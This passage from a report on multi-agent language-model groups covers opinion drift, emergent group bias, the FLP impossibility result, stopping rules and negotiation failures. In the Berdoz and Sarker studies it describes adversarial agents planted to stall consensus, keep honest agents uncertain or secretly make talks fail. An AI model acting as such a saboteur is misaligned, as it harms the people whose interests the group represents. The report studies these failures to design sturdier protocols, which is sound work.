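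| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 | Exaggerated support for roads |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | Moved every opinion towards roads |

Exaggeration on both sides largely cancels out in a balanced group, but a one-sided distortion pushes opinions in the same direction every time. With Claude, for instance, a mild preference for roads (0.35) reached the listeners as 0.24.

Such distortions are easy to overlook because they may leave the order of opinions intact. If every opinion arrived 0.02 too low, the correlation between the speakers' opinions and the listeners' readings would be a perfect 1, but a group that started at 0.50 and accepted what it heard would fall to 0.10 in 20 rounds. The correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 measured for all four models therefore don't rule out drift.

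If agents with the same distortion put a weight of 0.2 on their starting opinions, their opinions stop falling at about 0.42. Correcting the model's overconfidence when it reads comments doesn't remove a one-sided distortion, because the correction works equally in both directions.

The experiment can't show whether the distortion occurs in writing or reading, since the same model did both. A group can avoid much of the problem by sending the number along with the explanation. An observer can detect the distortion by giving an agent a known position, asking another agent to infer it from the first agent's message, and comparing the inferred position with the known one. The average difference between them matters more than their correlation.

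### Groups that prefer what their members don't

Interaction can also give a group a preference that its members didn't have individually. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. The agents remember only their last five encounters, and nobody tells them they belong to a larger group. Still, nearly all groups eventually settle on a single word.

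Flint and colleagues tested eleven pairs of words with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. They compared the word that agents favoured before interacting with the word that groups settled on. Some groups amplified an existing preference. Others developed a preference although their members started out neutral, and some chose the word that their members had initially disfavoured. With "her" and "his", agents on all four models started with almost the same preference, but QwQ and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

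Neutral agents can produce a biased group because their choices depend on what they remember. An agent may choose evenly between two words when its memory is empty, but favour one of them after some successes and failures. Testing single agents with empty memories won't reveal this.

Such a tendency matters more in larger groups. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck can quickly win, but in a larger one the luck averages out and the tendency decides the result. Condorcet's jury theorem describes a similar effect. If each voter has a 52% chance of choosing A, A wins a majority about 54% of the time with 5 voters and about 90% of the time with 1,001.

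Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and let P_k(i, j) be the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The sum is the rate at which agents acquire memory k, and −x_k is the rate at which they replace it. In most cases, the only states that stay unchanged are the two in which all agents remember only the same word. Sometimes both are stable, meaning that the group returns to them after a small disturbance. Which one it reaches then depends on where it starts. Since all agents start with empty memories, and chance doesn't matter in a very large group, the group always reaches the same one.

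The number of agents needed for a predictable result ranged from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Individual Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal. Even large Llama groups often failed to settle on a word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

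To simulate large groups, Flint and colleagues first recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory. They then simulated the encounters with those probabilities instead of querying the models at every step. Direct tests with the models gave closely matching results. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that the simulations covered groups of up to a million agents. He also notes that the study measures a mismatch between individual and group choices in a simple game, which is different from a departure from human values.

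The agents in the game had no reason to choose either word except to match their partners. Agents that represent teams with real interests may be harder to sway. The result is most relevant when a group needs a convention, such as a file format or a default setting, and its members have little reason to prefer one option. An organisation that cares which convention its agents adopt should specify it in their instructions.

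### Practical checks

The most useful check is to record every agent's answer before it sees the others'. These independent answers give the group a result to fall back on, such as the median cap of 48, and later show whether the discussion changed the group's opinion. Recording them takes little extra work, because agents usually write an initial answer anyway. Software should store the answers as numbers or fixed choices, since a written summary could distort them.

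An observer can compare the agents' final positions with their initial ones. A result outside the starting range needs an explanation. If the group moved within the range, the observer can look for the first agent that changed its position and check whether it cited new evidence, such as a document or a corrected calculation, or only said that it found the others persuasive.

On test questions with known answers, the observer can also count how many of the group's answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right. Suppose the counts are 20 and 8. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. It is better to count each group answer once than to count every agent, because agents in the same discussion influence one another.

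The next step is to repeat the discussion several times from the same positions to see how much the outcome depends on chance. A few runs with the same outcome are not enough to rule chance out. If 30% of discussions end differently from the rest, the chance of seeing none of them is 17% in five runs and 3% in ten.

The observer can then change the starting positions. In the following example, the seven agents first discuss their original ideals, which average 48, and then repeat the discussion with every ideal raised by 20 points. The final caps are invented to show the patterns, and real results will be less tidy.

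| Final caps with the original ideals | Final caps with higher ideals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 48 every time | 68 every time | No drift |
| Anywhere from 43 to 53 | Anywhere from 63 to 73 | Chance |
| 53 every time | 63 every time | A pull towards 58 |
| 44 every time | 64 every time | A one-sided distortion |

Other runs can change one detail at a time, such as who speaks first or which option comes first in the list. If the result changes, the group isn't responding only to the merits of the options. Flint and colleagues presented the words in random order for this reason. If the system will use seven agents, the tests should too, since a group of three may behave differently.

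No organisation can repeat every decision this often, but it can test a sample of typical decisions when it sets up a group, and again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the number of agents. Old results don't reliably predict how a new model will behave. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in the experiment that used them, software updated the opinions and the models only wrote and read short comments. The figures on debate and conformity mostly come from older or smaller models, and even those models differed widely from one another. In Abedini and colleagues' tests, agents running on the more recent models seldom gave up a correct answer when no adversary was present.

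## Deciding when to stop: deadlock, timeouts and agreements that dissolve

Even a discussion among sensible, honest agents needs a rule for when to stop. A group that stops too early may adopt a majority view that would have changed in the next round. Continuing too long adds messages that change nothing and gives opinions more time to drift. The discussion may also never finish if an agent stops responding, no agent recognises that the group has agreed, or some agents would rather have no deal.

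### Waiting for a silent agent

Suppose six of the seven agents have split three to three on whether the cap should be 45 or 50, and the seventh hasn't answered. If it has crashed, the others have to break the tie without it. But if it is only slow, its vote may arrive after some agents have broken the tie one way, and agents that count the late vote may decide the other way.

Language-model agents make this dilemma worse because their speeds vary so much. When Ruan and colleagues ran three models together on competition mathematics, the fastest took 5.8 seconds per round on average and the slowest took 370.6. Leaving out one slow model wouldn't solve this, because the slowest model changes from round to round. On easier school mathematics, it was DeepSeek-R1 in half of the rounds and GPT-5 mini in 42%.

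Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no procedure fully solves the problem under certain assumptions. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of Lynch's work, traces their result to databases in which several machines have to commit the same transaction. The result surprised researchers because a single failure of a very simple kind is enough to rule out a full solution.

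*Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) states the assumptions behind the FLP result. Messages may take any length of time, and agents may run at any speed. One agent may crash, stopping for good without warning, but it never sends anything false. The procedure is deterministic, so an agent that has received the same messages always does the same thing next. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that two or more agents reach consensus.

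### Why the vote can stay open for ever

The proof concerns states of the discussion that are still open, meaning the group could end up with either 45 or 50 depending on which messages arrive first. Once any agent has decided, the state is no longer open, because the others have to match that decision. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) therefore describes the proof as a strategy for an adversary that controls message timing. If the adversary can start from an open state and always move to another, no agent ever decides.

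An open starting state must exist. A sequence of eight starting states leads from all seven agents preferring 45 to all of them preferring 50, with one agent's preference changed at each step. The first state has to end in 45 and the last in 50. If none of the eight were open, two neighbouring states would have different, fixed outcomes, although they differ only in the preference of one agent, say agent 4. But agent 4 may crash before it sends anything. The other six then can't tell the two states apart, so they must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction. *On the Power of Impersonation Attacks* (2010) uses the same comparison for attackers that impersonate an agent.

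The adversary also has to deliver every message eventually while keeping the outcome open. Suppose a message M is waiting in an open state, and delivering it would always settle the outcome, however many other messages arrived first. Then at some point, delivering M alone would settle the outcome at 45, but delivering one other message, M′, and then M would settle it at 50.

If M and M′ go to different agents, their order can't matter, because each agent receives the same message either way, so they must go to the same agent. But that agent may have crashed, so the others have to be able to decide without it. If they decide on 45, the agent may just be slow and receive M′ before M, which leads to 50. If they decide on 50, it may receive M alone, which leads to 45. Both cases are contradictions, so the adversary can always deliver M at a moment that leaves the state open.

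The adversary keeps the group undecided forever by repeating this step for the oldest waiting message. As *Time is not a Healer, but it Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (2023) states the result, any procedure that never violates agreement and can produce either decision has an endless run in which nobody decides. No agent needs to crash in that run. The possibility of a crash is enough, because it prevents the agents from simply waiting for one another.

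### Ways around the theorem

The endless run requires extremely unlucky timing, so real systems can still reach agreement. They can also avoid it by relaxing any of the theorem's assumptions, for example by assuming some limit on delays. Aegean, a system by Ruan and colleagues, assumes that messages will eventually start arriving within a fixed time, although nobody needs to know in advance when this reliable period begins. It treats an agent that reasons without end as failed, and if the agent leading the discussion stops responding, the others elect a new leader.

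Agents can also escape deadlock by tossing coins to break ties, which can make the chance of staying undecided shrink towards zero as the rounds go on. Language models already choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't guarantee agreement unless the procedure uses that randomness to bring the agents' choices together.

Most groups of AI agents will probably use a deadline and accept that they may reach it without an agreement. The deadline needs a single clock. Suppose each agent counts the votes itself, and a cap of 48 passes if five agents vote for it by noon. If the fifth vote reaches one agent just before noon and another just after, the first adopts 48 and the second concludes that the vote failed, so one program should record the votes and announce the result to everybody. That program needs a backup, because the agents will be left waiting again if it crashes.

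### Groups that time out without an adversary

Slow messages can't explain every failure to decide. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, many groups never finished, even though every message arrived on time and no agent cared which number won.

In each round, an agent saw every agent's number from the previous round and a shortened version of its reasons. It then proposed a whole number and gave public reasons for it. After seeing the new proposals, it voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agreed number was valid only if an honest agent had started with it, so a compromise halfway between two starting numbers usually wouldn't have counted.

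Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without adversaries, using two sizes of the Qwen3 model and groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents.

| Games without adversaries | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there were no adversaries | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there might be adversaries | 59.1% |

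The agents would have agreed on a valid number almost immediately if they had all followed a simple convention, such as announcing their starting numbers and then adopting the lowest. But the instructions didn't include one. Each agent was supposed to look at what most of the others were proposing and choose a number that would help the group agree, which gives little guidance when 16 agents start with different numbers.

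The larger model's success rate was 16 points lower when the instructions warned that adversaries might be present, even though there were none, and agreement took roughly twice as long. The warning may not be the whole cause, because the instructions without it also told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another. An organisation that warns its agents about hostile participants should still test whether the warning stops them from agreeing.

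### How adversaries block the vote to stop

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversarial agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate. Most games timed out, and groups seldom stopped with an invalid result.

The adversaries had little reason to steer the group towards a particular number, because their instructions counted a timeout as a win. They only had to keep the honest agents uncertain. An honest agent that saw one number out of line couldn't tell whether it came from an adversary or from an honest agent not yet persuaded. The honest agents also had conflicting instructions. They were told that all agents had to propose the same number to win, but also, in the voting instructions, that some might never agree and that this was okay. An agent that took the first instruction literally could wait for the adversary until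 time ran out.

The stopping rule added to the difficulty because it required votes from two thirds of all agents, counting the adversaries. The table shows how many of the other agents must vote to stop if no adversary does.

| Adversarial agents | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

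With three or four adversaries, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round. If each has a 90% chance of voting to stop once they hold the same number, all eight will do so in 43% of rounds, and at least six in 96%. The lower chance of a unanimous vote would by itself cause only a delay, since the agents have 50 rounds. It becomes a deadlock if one honest agent keeps refusing to stop, or if some agents change their numbers again while they wait.

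A lower threshold could instead end the game before the agents agree. If six votes out of twelve were enough, four adversaries and two hasty honest agents could stop it while the other six still held different numbers.

Letting a program decide when to stop would be safer than letting the agents vote on it. The program could end the game as soon as eight of the twelve agents hold the same number, and announce that number as the decision. Only one number can have eight supporters, and since at most four of them are adversaries, at least four honest agents must support it. The honest agents would still have to converge, but they would no longer have to recognise that they had.

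The experiment covers two fairly small models from one family, Qwen, and one adversarial strategy. Each setting with adversaries had 25 runs, so an observed success rate of about 50% would be compatible with a true rate from 32% to 68%. The large gap between the two models also suggests that stronger models could have very different success rates.

### Majorities that don't last

A temporary agreement is easier to mistake for success than a timeout, which shows that the group hasn't agreed. In Ruan and colleagues' example, the majority moved from 17 to the correct answer, 13, after one round, so a program that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer.

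Older agreement procedures, such as the Paxos protocol for computer networks, make a value permanent once a majority has accepted it. This works for machines that don't reconsider, but language-model agents may change their answers when they read one another's reasoning. Ruan and colleagues measured how often this happens by letting Llama 3.1-8B and the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 exchange solutions.

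| Test | Model | Answers changed | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3.1-8B | 17 of 100 | 88% | 96% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 3.1-8B | 64 of 100 | 43% | 79% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 of 100 | 62% | 63% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Llama 3.1-8B | 70 of 90 | 3% | 54.4% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 90 | 70% | 72% |

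Aegean therefore accepts an answer only if enough agents give it for several rounds in a row. The default is two of three agents for two rounds. In the example, 17 has a majority in the first round, but 13 replaces it in the second, so the count starts again. If 13 still has a majority in the third round, Aegean accepts it.

On school mathematics, groups that stopped at the first majority were right 85% of the time, compared with about 98% for groups whose majority had to last two rounds. Requiring three or four rounds didn't improve accuracy further, and four rounds took about twice as long as one. Requiring more agents to agree didn't help either. On olympiad problems, groups of five scored about 43% whether they needed three, four or five matching answers.

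Aegean also saves time by not waiting for slow agents once enough others agree. With three commercial models, it took 8.0 seconds per school mathematics problem, compared with 49.2 for a system that waited for every agent. Its accuracy was at most 2.5 points lower on any test. The largest loss was on the olympiad problems, where an agent that takes longer may be the one that finds the solution.

Extra rounds catch wrong majorities only if those majorities tend to break up. If a wrong majority has a 30% chance of breaking up in each round, requiring it to last two rounds catches 30% of them, and requiring four rounds catches 66%. If the agents conform to the majority, a wrong majority may never break up, in which case extra rounds only make it look more reliable.

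### Do agents improve when they see better answers?

Ruan and colleagues prove that the answers Aegean returns never get worse over time, assuming that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. They treat the results in the table above as support for this assumption, but some of the figures contradict it. On AIME, Llama scored 54.4% after reading DeepSeek's solutions, 70% of which were correct. On school mathematics, it scored 96% against DeepSeek's 98%.

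DeepSeek's stable scores are ambiguous too, although Ruan and colleagues conclude that strong models filter out bad reasoning. On MMLU, DeepSeek changed only one answer in 100 despite having 38 wrong, and an agent that ignored all the others would look equally stable. On AIME, it changed ten answers but gained only about two correct ones, so some changes may have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

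Pairing a strong model with a weak one is also a favourable test, because most of the good reasoning comes from one side. When Wynn and colleagues studied debates in small groups, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Aegean's rule is a sensible way to avoid hasty decisions, but its guarantee of improvement doesn't hold for agents that can be talked out of a correct answer.

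The assumption doesn't make sense for preferences. A cap of 52 is better than 48 for the agent whose ideal is 56 and worse for the agent whose ideal is 40, so no amount of reasoning will show that one of these caps is better for both.

### When no deal suits everyone

Agents with conflicting interests compare each proposal with the fallback, the outcome they get if the talks fail. The deals that every agent prefers to the fallback make up what negotiators call the zone of possible agreement, which may be empty.

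Suppose the seven teams each manage their own spending if they can't agree on a shared cap. Every agent prefers this fallback to a cap more than 6 points from its ideal. The agent with an ideal of 40 accepts caps from 34 to 46, and the agent with an ideal of 56 accepts caps from 50 to 62. No cap is in both ranges, so the talks should end without a deal. If the agents agree anyway and nobody has learned anything new, at least one has accepted a cap that its team likes less than the fallback.

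*TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests two-party negotiations, including some in which no price suits both sides. In those cases, it counts an agreement as a failure. It also records whether the agent ended the talks itself or avoided a bad deal only because the other side walked away or time ran out.

Now suppose each agent accepts caps up to 10 points from its ideal. The agent at 40 accepts anything up to 50, the agent at 56 accepts anything from 46, and all seven accept caps from 46 to 50. The talks may still reach the deadline without a cap if the agent at 40 holds out for 46 and the agent at 56 holds out for 50, each waiting for the other to give in.

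### Deals that never reach a vote

Talks can also fail because nobody proposes the right deal. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) gives an example with three agents that each represent a group. One agent requested a plan, and another made the only offer, which needed all three votes. The table shows how many points each group would receive.

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting agent | Third agent |
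|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer chose the plan that gave its own group 77 points. This would have left the requesting agent's group 9 points below its fallback, so that agent voted no and every group got its fallback. Either compromise would have given the proposer's group at least 10 points more than that. Someone who saw only the vote would blame the agent that voted no, although it had asked for a plan that was good for all three.

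Ali ran 60 games of this kind with Qwen3-Next-80B in all three roles. The agent that stood to lose always asked for a plan that helped everyone, but only 6 of the 60 games ended in such a deal. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. The voters accepted all 37 offers that helped everyone, so they didn't cause the failures. The agent whose group would lose rejected each of the other 83 offers.

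Even 31 successes out of 60 is about what random choice would produce, since two of the four plans helped everyone. The requested plan helped all three groups in every game, so putting it to a vote should in theory have worked better, but Ali didn't test that rule. A program could also remove any plan that leaves a group below its fallback, but an agent could then overstate its fallback to remove plans it merely disliked.

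### One saboteur among five negotiators

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested longer negotiations in which one of five agents secretly tried to make the talks fail. The agents negotiated a project with five issues, such as its budget and location, and four options for each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. In each of up to 15 rounds, one agent proposed a complete deal and the others voted. The first deal with four of the five votes won. Two of the four honest agents were hard bargainers, told to hold out for more than their minimum.

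Every game contained a deal that all four honest agents preferred to their fallback, and they could pass it without the saboteur. The table shows how often the groups agreed. In an invalid agreement, an agent accepted less than its fallback.

| Model | All agreements | Invalid agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |
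| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

The highest agreement rate came with the most invalid agreements, so agreement rate alone is a poor measure of success. DeepSeek's result shows that a group can agree almost every time and still nearly always respect its members' limits.

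A deal needs four of the five votes, so if the saboteur votes no, all four honest agents must vote yes. Any one of them can then block a deal by holding out for more. Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72% of the proposals that were better than their own fallback, and Grok's rejected 81%. When an honest agent proposed a deal that suited every honest agent, it passed only 9% of the time in the Gemini groups and 11% in the Grok groups. The deals that did pass took more than 12 rounds on average, close to the deadline. Some agents also voted against a deal because, according to their private reasoning, they expected the saboteur to vote no and assumed the deal was lost.

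Sarker and colleagues let the agents keep trust scores from one game to the next. The agents usually identified the saboteur within five games, but the scores alone didn't significantly improve their agreement rate. Instructions on how to use the scores did help Grok. In groups with only one hard bargainer, its agreement rate rose from 45.5% without scores to 68.5% under two of the three scoring methods. Gemini's gains were smaller.

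### Unanimity, supermajorities and a vote at the deadline

A group's stopping rule determines how many agents can block a decision. If q of N agents must agree, any N − q + 1 of them can block a decision. Among seven agents, one can block a decision that must be unanimous, three can block one that needs two thirds (five votes), and four can block one that needs a simple majority. A vote between two options at the deadline always produces a decision if the group has a rule for ties.

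Making decisions harder to block also makes it easier to override a minority. Before the 60 games described above, Ali used GPT-4.1 to run 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, playing two versions of each game under each voting rule. A simple majority passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 left a group worse off than its fallback. Unanimity passed only two offers, and both helped everyone.

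Agents with no interests to defend seldom have trouble reaching unanimity. Kaesberg and colleagues had groups of three answer general-knowledge questions in at most five turns. Groups under a consensus rule could finish in the first turn, while groups that voted had to talk for three turns first.

| Rule | Decided at the first opportunity | Went to the five-turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| More than half agree | 80.0% | 0.5% |
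| More than two thirds agree | 79.3% | 0.5% |
| All agree | 59.5% | 2.7% |
| One vote each | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Full ranking | 91.2% | 1.0% |
| 25 points to divide | 94.0% | 0.5% |
| Approval of any number of options | 26.7% | 59.0% |

Unanimity was slower than the other consensus rules but produced about the same number of correct answers. These agents were very agreeable and often just improved the first agent's draft, so they had few real disagreements to settle. When GPT-4.1 agents had conflicting interests, the same requirement blocked 22 of 24 offers. A stopping rule that works on quiz questions may therefore fail in a negotiation.

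What happens after the deadline also matters. If Kaesberg and colleagues' agents couldn't settle a vote in time, the system used the first agent's answer. That is harmless when no agent is trying to win, but a strategic first agent could get its way by prolonging the tie. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), an outside authority decides whatever the parties leave open after 15 turns, which favours any party that expects the authority to take its side. The study also counts only formal acceptance as agreement, so talks are recorded as failed if the parties' proposals converge but are still labelled as counter-offers.

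For the spending cap, the median of the initial reports is a reasonable fallback. If the reports are honest, the fallback is 48, and no other cap can win unanimous support, because raising it would hurt the agents that want a lower cap and lowering it would hurt those that want a higher one. Under a unanimity rule, discussion can then change the result only by changing what some agents want, for example when one of them produces the signed contract. Stalling helps only the agents that already prefer 48 to the proposed cap.

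### Checking the decision against an outside source

A unanimous agreement that lasts several rounds can still be wrong, and asking the same agents to check it helps less than one might expect. Kaesberg and colleagues let agents challenge a final answer and propose a new one. The agents challenged 75% of the incorrect answers the experimenters planted, but when they challenged their own group's answers, the replacements were no better overall. Seeing the earlier discussion also made them less willing to object, so a reviewer should probably see the answer without the transcript.

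A check against an outside source, such as a database or a signed contract, doesn't depend on the agents' opinions. But correcting a few agents may not be enough if they go back to copying the others. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, studied this with 16 copies of a record, 14 of them wrong. In an ordinary update, an agent reads three random copies and overwrites a random copy with the majority value. A check overwrites a random copy with the correct value. All the checks happen before the ordinary updates resume.

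Nine checks reduce the expected number of wrong copies from 14 to about 7.8, just under half of the 16 copies. The reduction isn't larger because some checks land on copies that are already right. After that, chance largely decides which value spreads, and the correct one wins only 52% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 23 checks, though 16 would guarantee success if each went to a different copy. A single lookup would also be enough if the system could write the result to every copy at once, so a group that finds the right answer should send it to all its members together.

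Gupta also tested how language models update such a record. GPT-4.1 mini matched the majority of the three reports in 381 of 384 cases, which is nearly pure copying, while the smaller GPT-4.1 nano did so in 302. Gupta then compared making 12 checks at the start, spreading them throughout and making them at the end, with 18 trials of each schedule per model. The differences were too uncertain to favour any schedule. The models had no information except the reports, so following the majority was reasonable. Agents that can examine evidence may behave differently.

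A program can check facts about the spending cap even though there is no correct value to compare it with. It can confirm that the cap covers the teams' contractual payments and lies within the range of their original reports, and it can have each team confirm that its agent stated the team's ideal cap correctly. These checks should run before anyone acts on the decision. The group also needs a limit on retries after a failed check. If a check wrongly passes 10% of bad decisions and the group submits five of them, the chance that at least one passes is 41%.
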